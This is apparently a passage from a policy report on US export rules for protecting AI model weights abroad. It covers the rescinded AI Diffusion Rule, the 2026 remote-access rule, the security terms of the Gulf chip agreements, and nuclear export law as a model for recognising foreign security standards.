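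Paragraph 13(d) comes closest to giving credit for another government's security commitments. When BIS judged whether foreign owners might influence a company, it would consider any relevant agreements on security or exchanging information. A treaty on protecting classified information, for instance, could have helped a company from a friendly country, but only on the question of ownership. The company's data centre would still have needed its yearly American attestation.

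Even a highly secure foreign data centre could be ineligible to store controlled model weights because of its owner's nationality. Suppose a Polish-owned company had a data centre in Warsaw that could withstand a foreign intelligence service and also met FedRAMP High. If Poland had an arrangement with the United States, the company could have obtained national status and bought chips. But paragraph 8 would have barred it from storing a controlled model's weights there, because its headquarters were in Poland. If an American company had taken over operation of the same data centre, the weights could have been stored there.

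Paragraph 8 does not explicitly allow BIS to authorise exceptions, unlike paragraphs 4 and 7, which ban transferring chips to certain buyers and training advanced models abroad. BIS could presumably still have negotiated different terms in an individual licence, but a host country could hardly have planned its security laws around that possibility.

The limits on quantity did not depend on a site's security either. Under BIS's paragraph 6, a company with universal status could place at most 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside the United States and the allied countries, and at most 7 per cent in any one of those other countries. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. These limits made sense if the aim was to keep computing power among allies, which security alone could not achieve.

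So the reading is right, except that it makes the rule sound slightly more consistent than it was. A company with validated end-user status had to meet the American standard even in allied countries, while some facilities there did not have to meet any particular standard. BIS did not compare foreign protection with its own in either case. The phrase "consistent with" FedRAMP High allowed a little flexibility, and might have let an assessor accept a local measure that did the same job as an American control. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate might also have been useful evidence. But the assessor would still have been testing the site against the American standard.

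### Why the government dropped the rule

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The security conditions in paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 were not due for another eight months, so there is no evidence of how well they would have worked, what they would have cost, or whether host countries would have accepted them.

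The Commerce Department's objections went beyond data-centre security. According to the Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*, the department told exporters that the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements. Swanson (2025), in *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule*, adds that the agency complained of diplomatic tension with countries the rule had put in a second tier. Morrison Foerster likewise mention protests from industry and from American partners and allies.

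The rule's defenders also had reasonable arguments. In its public guidance, BIS presented the three-year plan for chip exports as a way to give companies predictability while slowing the spread of the most advanced models and largest clusters. Universal status would have let a large cloud company avoid applying for licences country by country. Nobody can recall model weights after a theft, so it is sensible to set security conditions before the files leave the country.

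The complaint about second-tier countries is the most relevant to equivalence. Under Supplement No. 10, a country could not earn the treatment that allies received by showing that it protected data centres well. Equivalence would have given Poland or India that opportunity. It would not have satisfied companies that objected to licences and paperwork in general, and they might have disliked another round of government assessments just as much.

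Dropping the rule was slow. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) explains that the head of BIS, Jeffery Kessler, told enforcement officials to ignore the rule until its formal repeal. Older controls stayed in force, including licences for chips bound for China and most of the Middle East. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS later had to clarify that its promise not to enforce the rule did not cover chips for companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country, because the licence requirement for those chips was older than the rule.

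The announcement also led to a dispute about procedure. Under the Congressional Review Act, federal agencies must send new rules to Congress, which can vote to overturn them. According to Pillsbury, a law firm, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, in November 2025 whether the Commerce Department's press release was itself such a rule. GAO issued its decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), in May. The case was about Congress's right to review the announcement, so it could not settle how well model weights abroad should be guarded. GAO also has no power to make an agency enforce a rule.

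The government withdrew a draft of a new rule in March 2026, and Supplement No. 10 was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in late August. For a year and a half, the United States' requirements for foreign data centres were published, but operators knew that BIS would not enforce them. A cautious operator might have followed the conditions anyway, in case they came back, but it had no legal need to.

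### The November 2026 rule

BIS's interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), formally ended the old system when it took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule removed the export control on model weights, along with the validated end-user programme for data centres. It also removed the licence exceptions for allied countries and for small orders of chips, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

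According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the general validated end-user programme remains in place, as does an exception for companies that manufacture advanced chips. American rules also still apply to certain foreign-made chips anywhere in the world. None of these measures sets a general security standard for model weights.

The new rule mainly concerns whether exporters and data centres know their customers. Its licence requirement for data centres that serve companies from China, other embargoed countries or Macau depends on what the exporter knows about them. The limit on computing power for such customers is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (BIS's own measure), which is low by the standards of AI data centres. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 Nvidia H100 chips, or 334 of the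 newer B200s, would exceed it.

To show that it does not know of such customers, the exporter must collect records of the data centre's own checks, including checks on who directly or indirectly owns or controls each customer. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. National Law Review describes this as a duty to know the customer's customers.

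If a data centre starts renting out more than the limit to Chinese companies after delivery, whoever controls the chips needs permission for the change. Data centres that were already doing so before the rule came out must get a licence within 90 days of its effective date to continue. The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, if the exporter files a report.

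None of this measures security against theft. In a country with no other licence requirement, a data centre that left its server room unlocked but rented only to local banks would not need a licence under the new control. A neighbouring data centre with SL4 protection would need one if it rented a thousand H100s to a Chinese company. BIS has sensible reasons to care about the second data centre, but they concern who gets the computing power.

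BIS still judges individual countries under the rule. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. They also need one for the United Arab Emirates, except in transactions among entities BIS has approved in advance. For the first five countries, National Law Review reports that BIS will consider how effective their export controls are and how well their officials cooperate on enforcement. This is closer to equivalence than anything in Supplement No. 10, because BIS is assessing a foreign system. But the assessment concerns whether the country can stop chips from reaching China, and a good result helps only with a particular licence.

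The rule also treats companies differently depending on where they are headquartered. Companies headquartered in the United States can receive chips in those five countries without the new licence if the supplier reports each month on what it sent and to whom. Local companies have no comparable exemption, even if their security is better. BIS has also warned that it may impose new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion, or downgrade their status in the export-control system, but the rule does not ease requirements for countries that protect model weights.

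BIS (2026) defends the rule as a way to stop companies from getting round existing chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. The loophole seems to have been real. National Law Review notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips after the United States tightened its controls on China, and that data centres there could sell computing power to Chinese customers.

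Critics mostly question whether BIS had the power to close the loophole this way. WilmerHale point out that BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover providing computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, but Congress has not passed it. BIS also claims that some of these arrangements have been illegal since 2023, a claim that National Law Review ridicules and Morrison Foerster call contestable. Holland & Knight expect a significant new compliance burden across the industry.

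The law firms mention the end of the weight control only briefly, perhaps because no company had ever had to comply with it. Export law now mostly leaves developers to decide how well to protect their weights, whether the weights are in the United States or abroad. A developer has good reason to protect files that cost so much to produce, but it bears only part of the harm if a foreign intelligence service steals them, so it will probably spend less on protection than its government would like.

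## What security terms did the Gulf agreements set?

The Gulf agreements commit the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to protecting American AI technology, but the governments have published few of the details. From what is public, the United States seems to trust particular companies and impose its own conditions on them. It doesn't seem to have found that either country's protection is equivalent to its own.

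### What the governments have made public

The United States and the UAE announced their "AI Acceleration Partnership" in May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. The official summary, the US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, is four paragraphs long. In it, the governments promise a one-gigawatt AI data centre, the first part of a five-gigawatt cluster, which will meet "robust US security standards", but they don't name the standards.

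G42, an Emirati AI company, was to lead a group of American partners in building the cluster, according to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). OpenAI is one of the companies behind the first data centre, Stargate UAE. If OpenAI runs its best models there, their weights will have to be there too.

KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* quotes a White House statement that the UAE made "historic commitments" to further align its national security regulations with American ones, including strong protections against diverting American technology. This is closer to harmonisation than to equivalence, because the UAE agreed to make its rules more like America's and the United States did not agree to accept different ones.

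The UAE's ambassador in Washington described a "Regulated Technology Environment" for approved Emirati organisations that acquire controlled American technology (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*). These organisations must follow physical and cybersecurity protocols, with regular audits, third-party validation and oversight by both governments. He did not list the protocols or explain what happens if an organisation fails an audit.

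The two governments also promised to set up a working group within 30 days to monitor progress. Its first interagency meeting took place on 26 March 2026, ten months after the announcement. According to Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*, the American side promised the UAE continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance". UAE Preferred lists five American departments and Emirati companies among the participants, so the group monitoring the agreement includes the companies whose compliance is in question.

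Even less is public about the terms for Saudi Arabia, which signed a memorandum of understanding on AI with the United States in November 2025. That month the Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. Each could buy computing power equal to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors. NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* reports that both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but people familiar with the deals declined to describe the conditions.

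The companies' own public promises are mostly about Chinese suppliers. G42 promised to divest from Huawei, and Humain promised not to buy Huawei equipment. These promises may reduce the risk of hidden access through Chinese hardware, but an outsider can't learn from them whether a dishonest technician could copy a model.

It is reasonable to keep some terms secret, since a detailed description of a site's defences would help an attacker. But the governments could name the standard and the attackers it is meant to stop without revealing much. After all, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had published its own conditions for foreign data centres in 2025.

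### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

The UAE's legal position improved on 10 July 2026, when a new BIS rule took effect. American export law sorts countries into groups that help determine when exporters need a licence. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, removed the UAE from two groups that face restrictions over missiles and over chemical and biological weapons, and added it to group A:5, alongside close American allies. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* reports that no other Middle Eastern state has the same status.

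On its own, this change would have freed most companies in the UAE from needing licences for advanced AI chips. BIS was then enforcing its chip licence requirement mainly against countries in certain restricted groups, and it exempted any that were also in A:5. So BIS wrote a special provision to keep the requirement for the UAE, except for the government and companies on a list.

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips under the July rule |
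|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No licence needed, and no expiry date |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | Licence needed, but BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Licence needed unless BIS adds them to the list |

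Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) calls this an "entity-specific approval framework". Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) explains that the rule widens access to licence exceptions but leaves the licence requirements in place, contrary to press coverage that described controlled goods as licence-free for the whole country.

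A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser. BIS says it will assess American security and foreign-policy interests case by case, taking into account the applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record". It gives this test for companies seeking easier access to military and other sensitive goods, but presumably applies it to chips too, because companies use the same procedure for them.

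BIS assesses the applicant rather than how well Emirati law protects data centres, and 30 days is a short time to inspect a data centre. BIS also left the list's address column blank for G42 and Core42, so it approved the two companies without publicly tying the approval to particular buildings.

G42 and Core42's approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. If they have not become "U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep their status. The rule doesn't define "U.S. companies". June Park, a political economist interviewed in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026), says becoming one could mean moving their headquarters, accepting an American parent company or changing their shareholders. She expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the status without restructuring the companies.

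If G42 moved its headquarters to the United States in March 2027 and changed nothing at its data centres, it would satisfy the condition. The move would have some value, because it would give American courts and officials more power over the company. But the locks, staff and networks in Abu Dhabi would be the same, so the sites would be no harder to break into, and the host state would still have the power to enter them.

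BIS said it treated the UAE more favourably because the country is a Major Defense Partner of the United States, helped in the war against Iran, and invests heavily in America. It also considers the country a regional leader in controlling trade in sensitive goods. The first three are reasons to regard the UAE as a friend, and the last is a judgement about smuggling.

The United States also has an export control officer stationed in the UAE, where BIS says it works with Emirati authorities to stop smuggling networks from diverting American goods. An officer in the country can presumably follow up a suspicious shipment faster than one in Washington. But BIS does not describe the post as a way to check who can log in to a server, and stolen weights can be sent abroad over a network without any physical shipment.

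The July rule also removed a useful way of imposing security conditions. BIS can attach terms to an export licence, but G42 and Core42 no longer need a licence for new chips, and the rule contains no security standard for their data centres. Older licence terms may still cover chips they have already received. The Regulated Technology Environment may cover the rest through the agreement between the two governments, but the public texts do not show whether it does.

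The November 2026 rule did not change the basic arrangement. According to Holland & Knight, it still exempts transactions in the UAE that involve only preapproved entities. The April deadline probably still applies. Ending the export control on model weights removed a possible obstacle for American developers that want to store their weights in Abu Dhabi.

### Two sites under American conditions

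The most detailed public account of security at Gulf sites is Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026), which describes G42's arrangements and those for Shaheen III, a supercomputer at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia. The consultancy has an interest in the subject. It is the security consultant that the US Commerce Department approved for part of Shaheen III, and its team helped to design G42's Regulated Technology Environment while at another firm. The paper discloses both roles and asks readers to weigh its analysis accordingly.

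At KAUST, the controls came from the conditions in the American export licence. The university already had a committee, dating from 2009, that evaluated proposals to use its computers. It adapted this system to screen users and their purposes, control AI models and manage data. The outside consultant improves on self-certification by giving the American government someone other than the operator to rely on.

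G42 runs a more automated system. According to Alvarez & Marsal, G42 developed it with both governments, and BIS has referred to it as a model for future licence conditions. The ambassador also mentions audits and outside validation, which supports the general description, but he was promoting the agreement. Neither he nor Alvarez & Marsal gives any audit results.

The firm's general design for such sites has six parts:

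- security of the building, hardware and network
- identity checks on users and limits on what they may do
- vetting and monitoring of staff
- checks on ownership and foreign influence
- tracking of equipment and of trained model weights
- continuous monitoring, with independent verification

Most of these also appeared in the conditions BIS published in 2025, and the design relies on the same American catalogue of controls, NIST SP 800-53. Neither arrangement offers much help to a host country that wants credit for a different national standard.

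Alvarez & Marsal offer good evidence that the controls allow useful work. The relevant part of Shaheen III ranked 22nd in the world for speed in June 2026, and G42 has produced a leading Arabic language model, Jais 2. But neither achievement shows that the controls prevent the theft of model weights. Jais 2 is especially weak evidence of that because its developers publish its weights.

The paper's section on the limits of its approach lists the protection of trained weights among the problems that "are not yet solved by the field". The threats it covers are copying the files and imitating a model by querying it many times. According to the paper, checking how customers use a data centre can also conflict with customers' confidentiality and with local data laws.

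The approach would also be slow to copy. KAUST and G42 had the support of their heads of state, individually negotiated licence terms and years of expert advice. Alvarez & Marsal estimate that a typical large programme starting from nothing would need 12 to 36 months and spend a single-digit percentage of its total cost. They think the scarcest resource would be people who understand export law, AI security and cloud systems.

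### Is any of this equivalence?

The best argument for seeing equivalence here is that BIS judged the UAE as a country. It praised the UAE's trade controls and cited its commitment to protecting sensitive technology. It then moved the UAE into a more favourable country group, which brought benefits for many goods besides chips.

But BIS made an exception for AI chips, keeping the licence requirement for every company not on its list. It would have had no reason to do this if it had found that Emirati protection was good enough for the chips across the country. BIS published no comparison of Emirati and American data-centre security, and it didn't identify any Emirati standard that a company could meet instead of an American one.

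Saudi Arabia is even further from a country-wide finding. Park says the kingdom holds a licence that the United States can revoke for a particular product or user, whereas the UAE has a standing status in the regulations. She attributes the difference partly to the UAE's closer defence ties and partly to the resident officer, who may make Emirati compliance "more legible to Washington". She also suggests, more cautiously, that the UAE is ahead because it started earlier. None of these explanations depends on which country's data centres are better protected against theft.

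The Gulf cases are therefore better described as trust in named companies under imposed conditions, with some extra trust in the Emirati government. Alvarez & Marsal recommend a step towards equivalence, in which the United States would define what operators must demonstrate and let them demonstrate it by different means. A Gulf data centre could then replace an American control with a local one that worked as well. Each judgement would still be about one operator, and the host country's laws would matter only as part of the evidence.

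### Do the terms make the weights safe enough?

Most official concern has been about China. Previous American administrations feared that advanced chips sent to the UAE would leak to China, and NDTV Profit reports that some security officials in the Trump administration still worried about Emirati and Saudi ties to Beijing. EnterpriseAM reports that Huawei's cloud business has operated in Saudi Arabia since 2023 and that two Emirati state funds still invest in China. These ties give China more opportunities to ask for American technology, though they don't prove that anyone would pass it on.

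Alvarez & Marsal cite a median estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The estimate doesn't show how many, if any, came through the Gulf. Supporters of the deals think the danger of smuggling is exaggerated. The National (2025) reported one response that fears of AI hardware smuggling were "blown wildly out of proportion".

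For model weights, the host state deserves at least as much attention. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. His position could help G42 get protection from the police and armed forces, but it also puts an official responsible for the state's security interests at the head of the company guarding the machines. Emirati oversight of the Regulated Technology Environment would do little to reassure a developer that feared the Emirati state.

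Since 2019, Estonia has kept copies of important government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg, which Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonian permission. An American developer might reasonably want a similar promise from the UAE about rooms that hold model weights. The public statements about the Gulf agreements mention no such promise, and it would be a large concession for the UAE to make. Even if the UAE made it, the developer would need some way to detect whether officials had broken it.

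Critics have also questioned the motives for the approvals. An Abu Dhabi company bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, in a $500 million deal. Before the November 2026 elections, Democratic lawmakers asked whether the purchase had influenced decisions about chips and said they would investigate if they won control of Congress. If the purchase did influence them, the approvals would be weaker evidence that the companies' security was good.

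Data centres in the Gulf are also vulnerable to military attack. During the war with Iran, strikes in March 2026 hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and in September the company said it could not restore data held only in one of its zones there. Destroying a copy of the weights is much less serious than stealing it, because the developer can keep another copy at home. But after a strike, the operator may need to bring in emergency repair crews and move equipment quickly, which would make rules about escorts and locked doors harder to follow.

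One argument for the deals, made by Alvarez & Marsal, is that if American companies do not supply the Gulf, Chinese ones will, and the United States will lose influence over how the region's AI infrastructure is run. Huawei extended its AI model service to Saudi Arabia and the UAE in April 2026. Chinese competition is a good reason to sell chips to the Gulf under conditions, but a weaker reason to store the most dangerous models' weights there, since a company can build a large data centre and use it for less sensitive models.

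Supporters also claim that the deals improve security. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* calls the partnership a global benchmark for protecting AI models as well as chips and data. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that Core42's chief executive believes the July change will strengthen AI security. They could be right, because a company that expects to keep buying American chips has a strong reason to obey American conditions, and it may accept more scrutiny than one that the United States has shut out.

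Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a research organisation in Washington, describes a "lock-in effect" between the Gulf and large American cloud companies. The UAE has hundreds of billions of dollars at stake in the relationship and would risk much of it by stealing a model. That risk is probably the strongest protection the agreements provide against the host state, but it only deters theft if the UAE expects somebody to notice.

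## How does nuclear export law accept foreign protection without inspecting every facility?

American nuclear export law accepts another country's protection if it is at least comparable to an international guideline. The United States makes one finding for the whole country, based on a written promise from that country's government and any other information American officials can get. They don't have to visit every reactor or fuel store. For plutonium and highly enriched uranium, however, the United States must also approve each storage facility in advance.

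Nuclear export rules let a partner country rely on its own laws, guards and inspectors if they protect the material well enough. In the Gulf, by contrast, the United States imposed its own conditions on particular AI companies.

### From a government's promise to an export licence

Most major nuclear trade with the United States starts with an agreement between governments. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, in the U.S. Code's *Effect of international arrangements*, lists nine things the agreement must contain, including the partner's guarantee of "adequate physical security" for the nuclear material it receives. The guarantee also covers material the partner makes with American supplies, such as plutonium that forms in a reactor burning American uranium.

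GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011) counted 27 of these agreements in force. According to the National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023), negotiating one takes 400 days on average, and an agreement with a new partner can take a decade or more. The Secretary of State must give the President an unclassified assessment of each proposed agreement, with a classified annex, and Congress has time to object. The Gulf AI agreements could have used a similar arrangement to keep only the sensitive details secret.

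Section 123 doesn't define "adequate". The test comes from the U.S. Code's *Criteria governing United States nuclear exports*, which Congress passed in 1978. Foreign security measures count as adequate if they provide protection equivalent to what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses these exports, requires in its regulations. Those regulations must be "no less strict" than any international guidelines to which the United States subscribes. The NRC must also judge the regulations adequate, so it may demand more than the guidelines do.

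Section 110.42 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules (2013 edition) repeats the requirement of equivalent protection and refers to section 110.44 for the standard. Section 110.44, *Physical security standards* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires protection "at least comparable to the recommendations" in INFCIRC/225, the nuclear security guideline of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

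The regulations do not explain how "comparable" differs from "equivalent". The most sensible reading is probably that a country's measures may differ from the recommended ones but must protect the material at least as well. The wording supports this because it applies "comparable" to the protection rather than to the measures that provide it. A country could therefore replace a recommended fence with something else that delays an intruder for as long.

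Unlike a strict equivalence test, the NRC's test compares foreign protection with an international guideline rather than with security at American plants. This makes it easier for partners to accept, because they do not have to copy American law, but a foreign site could pass with less protection than the United States would require at home.

### What evidence does the NRC need?

Under section 110.44, the NRC relies on a written assurance from the recipient country's government that its measures meet the test, and on information from "country visits, information exchanges, or other sources". Because these sources are alternatives, the NRC can make a finding without anyone having visited the country.

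The section doesn't require the foreign government to explain how it meets the guideline, or say how much weight to give other evidence that conflicts with the assurance. The statute requires only a "reasonable judgment", according to the U.S. Code's *Export licensing procedures*, and lets the NRC use any information available to the federal government. That presumably includes intelligence reports, which may reveal more than the host government would volunteer.

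Suppose an American company wants to send fuel to a reactor in a country with six nuclear sites. The executive branch normally has 60 days to tell the NRC whether the export would harm American security and how well the country has kept its agreement. If the NRC already has a favourable finding on the country's physical security, it doesn't need a separate one for this reactor. The NRC must still apply the other export criteria, such as whether the IAEA's safeguards will cover the fuel.

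The licensing statute also saves work by letting the NRC make a single finding for several similar exports to the same country at about the same time. For a later export, the NRC can find that nothing important has changed since it approved the last one. Without provisions like these, a country-wide finding might reduce visits but still leave most of the paperwork.

Findings remain "subject to continuing review", but section 110.44 sets no timetable for reviews and lists no events that should trigger one, so the NRC could go years without reviewing a finding. It also has no guaranteed way to check a finding by visiting facilities. GAO found that the agreements gave American officials no specific right to enter foreign facilities, and that when officials did visit, countries met the guideline only about half the time.

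The President can override the NRC. If the commission cannot make the required findings, it must publish its decision and send him the application. He may still authorise the export if he determines that withholding it would seriously damage American non-proliferation aims or otherwise endanger national security. Congress then has 60 days to object.

One advantage of this apparent loophole is that a President who wants to supply a friendly country whose security is poor can do so openly, without pressuring the NRC to call the security good. By contrast, when the Bureau of Industry and Security gave the United Arab Emirates better export status in July 2026, it cited defence ties and investment alongside the country's trade controls, but an outsider could not tell how much each had counted.

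### How a recommendation gains legal force

The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), the fifth revision of INFCIRC/225, offers governments guidance on how to set up and run a system of physical protection. The guidance is not binding by itself, so a government that ignores it does not thereby break a treaty.

The recommendations in the IAEA guideline INFCIRC/225 are optional unless a law or an agreement makes them binding. Section 110.44 makes the guideline part of American export law, so the NRC has to apply it when judging a recipient country. The Australian government paper *developments in the iaea INFCIRC225* explains that two governments can also make the guideline the standard for material supplied under a nuclear agreement, which legally obliges the partner to follow it.

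The United States had a large part in writing the standard that it now applies to others. The NNSA, the American agency for nuclear security, led a five-year effort by the United States and other IAEA members to revise the standard, according to its fact sheet *IAEA Information Circular 225 Revision 5* (2012). Because other governments took part, they have more reason to accept the result than they would a purely American standard, though a sceptical partner might still conclude that it is following American rules under another name.

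In another section of the U.S. Code, Congress called for a review of whether the IAEA's recommendations are themselves adequate to deter theft and sabotage, with the results to go to the head of the agency. This is a sensible precaution because a country that matched a weak guideline would pass the test and still leave the material poorly protected.

### Three categories of material

INFCIRC/225 sorts nuclear material that has not been in a reactor into three categories, based on how useful its type and quantity would be in a weapon. The NRC's rules contain a matching table.

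| Fresh material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or uranium-233 | 2 kg or more | More than 500 g but less than 2 kg | More than 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | More than 1 kg but less than 5 kg | More than 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to at least 10% but less than 20% | None | 10 kg or more | More than 1 kg but less than 10 kg |
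| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched above the natural level but to less than 10% | None | None | 10 kg or more |

The quantities for enriched uranium refer to the uranium-235 in it, the part that sustains a chain reaction. Power-reactor fuel is usually enriched to about 5 per cent or less, so fresh fuel falls into Category III even when a site holds tonnes of it. Used fuel has separate rules.

The recommended protection for Category III material is an area with limited access. Category II material should be in a protected area inside that one, with a physical barrier and a way to detect intruders. Category I material should be in a further inner area, where people work under constant surveillance, for example by two employees watching each other.

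The guideline also recommends that, for Category I material, governments draw up a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers, both insiders and outsiders, that a site's security must be able to stop. The operator designs its defences around this description, and the national regulator uses it to evaluate them.

The test of comparable protection is hard to apply because each government writes its own threat description. One country might plan for four armed intruders and another for twelve with help from a guard, and both could truthfully say that they follow the guideline. The NRC could not tell whether the protection was comparable without knowing what each country had assumed, and governments usually keep these descriptions secret.

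A guideline for model weights could avoid this problem by specifying the attacker that every host country must defend against. RAND's security levels already do this, since SL4 refers to the same kind of intelligence operation wherever the data centre is. Host countries would still differ in how they stopped the attacker, but they couldn't meet the guideline by assuming a weaker one.

### What happens when the guideline changes

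When the IAEA publishes a new edition of INFCIRC/225, American export law does not automatically change. Section 110.44 cites a specific revision, and the NRC has to amend the section before it can apply another.

American export rules can take years to adopt a new revision of the IAEA's recommendations. The IAEA's *The Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* dates the corrected fourth revision to June 1999, and American rules adopting it took effect in December 2000, according to the Federal Register (2000). Revision 5 appeared in January 2011, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did not adopt it until July 2014. The NRC's *Export Controls and Physical Security Standards* (2014) kept Revision 4 as the test until 31 December that year to give countries enough time to meet the new recommendations.

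The United States judged foreign security by an outdated edition for almost four years. In July 2026, Section 110.44 still named Revision 5, more than 15 years after that edition was published. Using a standard that old may be tolerable for fences and vaults, but nuclear sites also face new threats, such as drones and cyberattacks.

A four-year delay would be much too long for model weights. RAND's scale has not existed that long, and in that time attackers may find ways round defences that seemed strong when a government approved them. A recognising government could name a fixed edition of the standard so that host countries knew what to meet. But it would need a short deadline for adopting new editions and a quicker procedure for urgent weaknesses, such as a flaw in the chips meant to keep weights encrypted.

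### When the United States must approve the facility

For some material, country-wide findings are not enough. Section 123 also requires a partner to guarantee that it will not store plutonium, uranium-233 or uranium enriched above 20 per cent in any facility that the United States has not approved in advance. The guarantee covers material that the United States supplied and material that the partner recovered from American supplies, for example by extracting plutonium from used fuel.

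A country can therefore have a favourable finding on its overall security and still need approval for a particular vault. Whether it needs approval depends on the type of material, with no minimum quantity, so a small store of separated plutonium requires it while a large store of ordinary reactor fuel does not.

Section 123 does not require a visit to a facility before approval, and it doesn't set a separate security standard for storage. The two governments can settle more detail in "subsequent arrangements", which the National Academies say can cover physical protection. The clause does not apply to certain defence agreements, and the President may leave it out of other agreements on much the same grounds that allow him to override the NRC.

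The United States relies on a country's general system to protect most nuclear material, but considers the individual facility when the material could be used in a bomb with little further work. The same division could work for model weights. A country-wide finding might be enough for models that need SL3 protection, with approval of each site for models whose theft could be catastrophic. This proposal is an inference from how section 123 treats plutonium, and no nuclear source makes it for weights.

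### How well does the comparison fit model weights?

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, draws heavily on nuclear institutions to propose an international agency that would certify countries' regulation of the most advanced AI. Only countries with certified regulation could import advanced chips, which would give them a strong incentive to qualify. Certification would apply to a whole country, but it would cover much more than security against theft.

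Belfield finds the comparison appealing because training a leading model takes a huge, expensive and visible facility and chips from very few suppliers. He notes that sensitive nuclear goods have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. He accepts that the case would be much weaker if developers found ways to train such models without large concentrations of computing power.

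His reasons apply better to chips and training than to finished weights. A satellite can photograph a data centre, and an inspector can count the chips inside, but weights are files that fit on a few drives. The comparison therefore has to be made again for weights, one feature at a time.

Stealing nuclear material leaves less in the store, so a careful stocktake should reveal the loss. Model weights can be stolen by copying, which leaves every file in place, so a stocktake would not reveal the theft.

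The nuclear advantage is smaller in practice. A 1993 study estimated that the United States had exported 17,500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and GAO reported that American agencies could verify the location of only 1,160 kilograms of it. Some partners had not replied in time and some figures did not match, so the rest was not necessarily missing. But the United States compared its records every year with only five partners, while Australia did so with all of its partners.

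A recognising government could keep a register of authorised copies of a model to show where the model had to be protected. The register would not reveal stolen copies, so the government would also need other evidence, such as records of how much data had left the servers and the results of simulated attacks.

Physical protection is mainly meant to stop thieves and saboteurs. Nuclear law uses other measures against a host government that wants to misuse the material. The partner country promises to use the material peacefully and needs American consent to transfer it to anyone else. IAEA inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons have not diverted the material they declared. The United States can also demand its material back if such a country explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement.

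Model weights have no equivalent of the nuclear safeguards against misuse by the host state. No international inspectors check whether a host state has copied a model, and demanding the weights back would achieve little, since the state could hand over the drives and keep a copy. A government that adopted only the test in section 110.44 would be addressing theft by outsiders but not by the host state. The test would therefore be safer to use with host countries that the government already trusts not to steal the weights.

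INFCIRC/225 and RAND's scale both allow stronger protection where theft would do more harm. This is worth copying, because a single standard would either waste money on harmless models or leave dangerous ones exposed. But the nuclear categories depend on quantities that anyone with the right instruments can measure, and no physical measurement can show whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon.

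A guideline for weights would also have to grade models by what they can do, as Google's policy does, rather than by quantity. More plutonium can make more bombs, but a single copy of a model, given enough chips, can do roughly what ten copies can. Extra copies matter because they give thieves more places to try.

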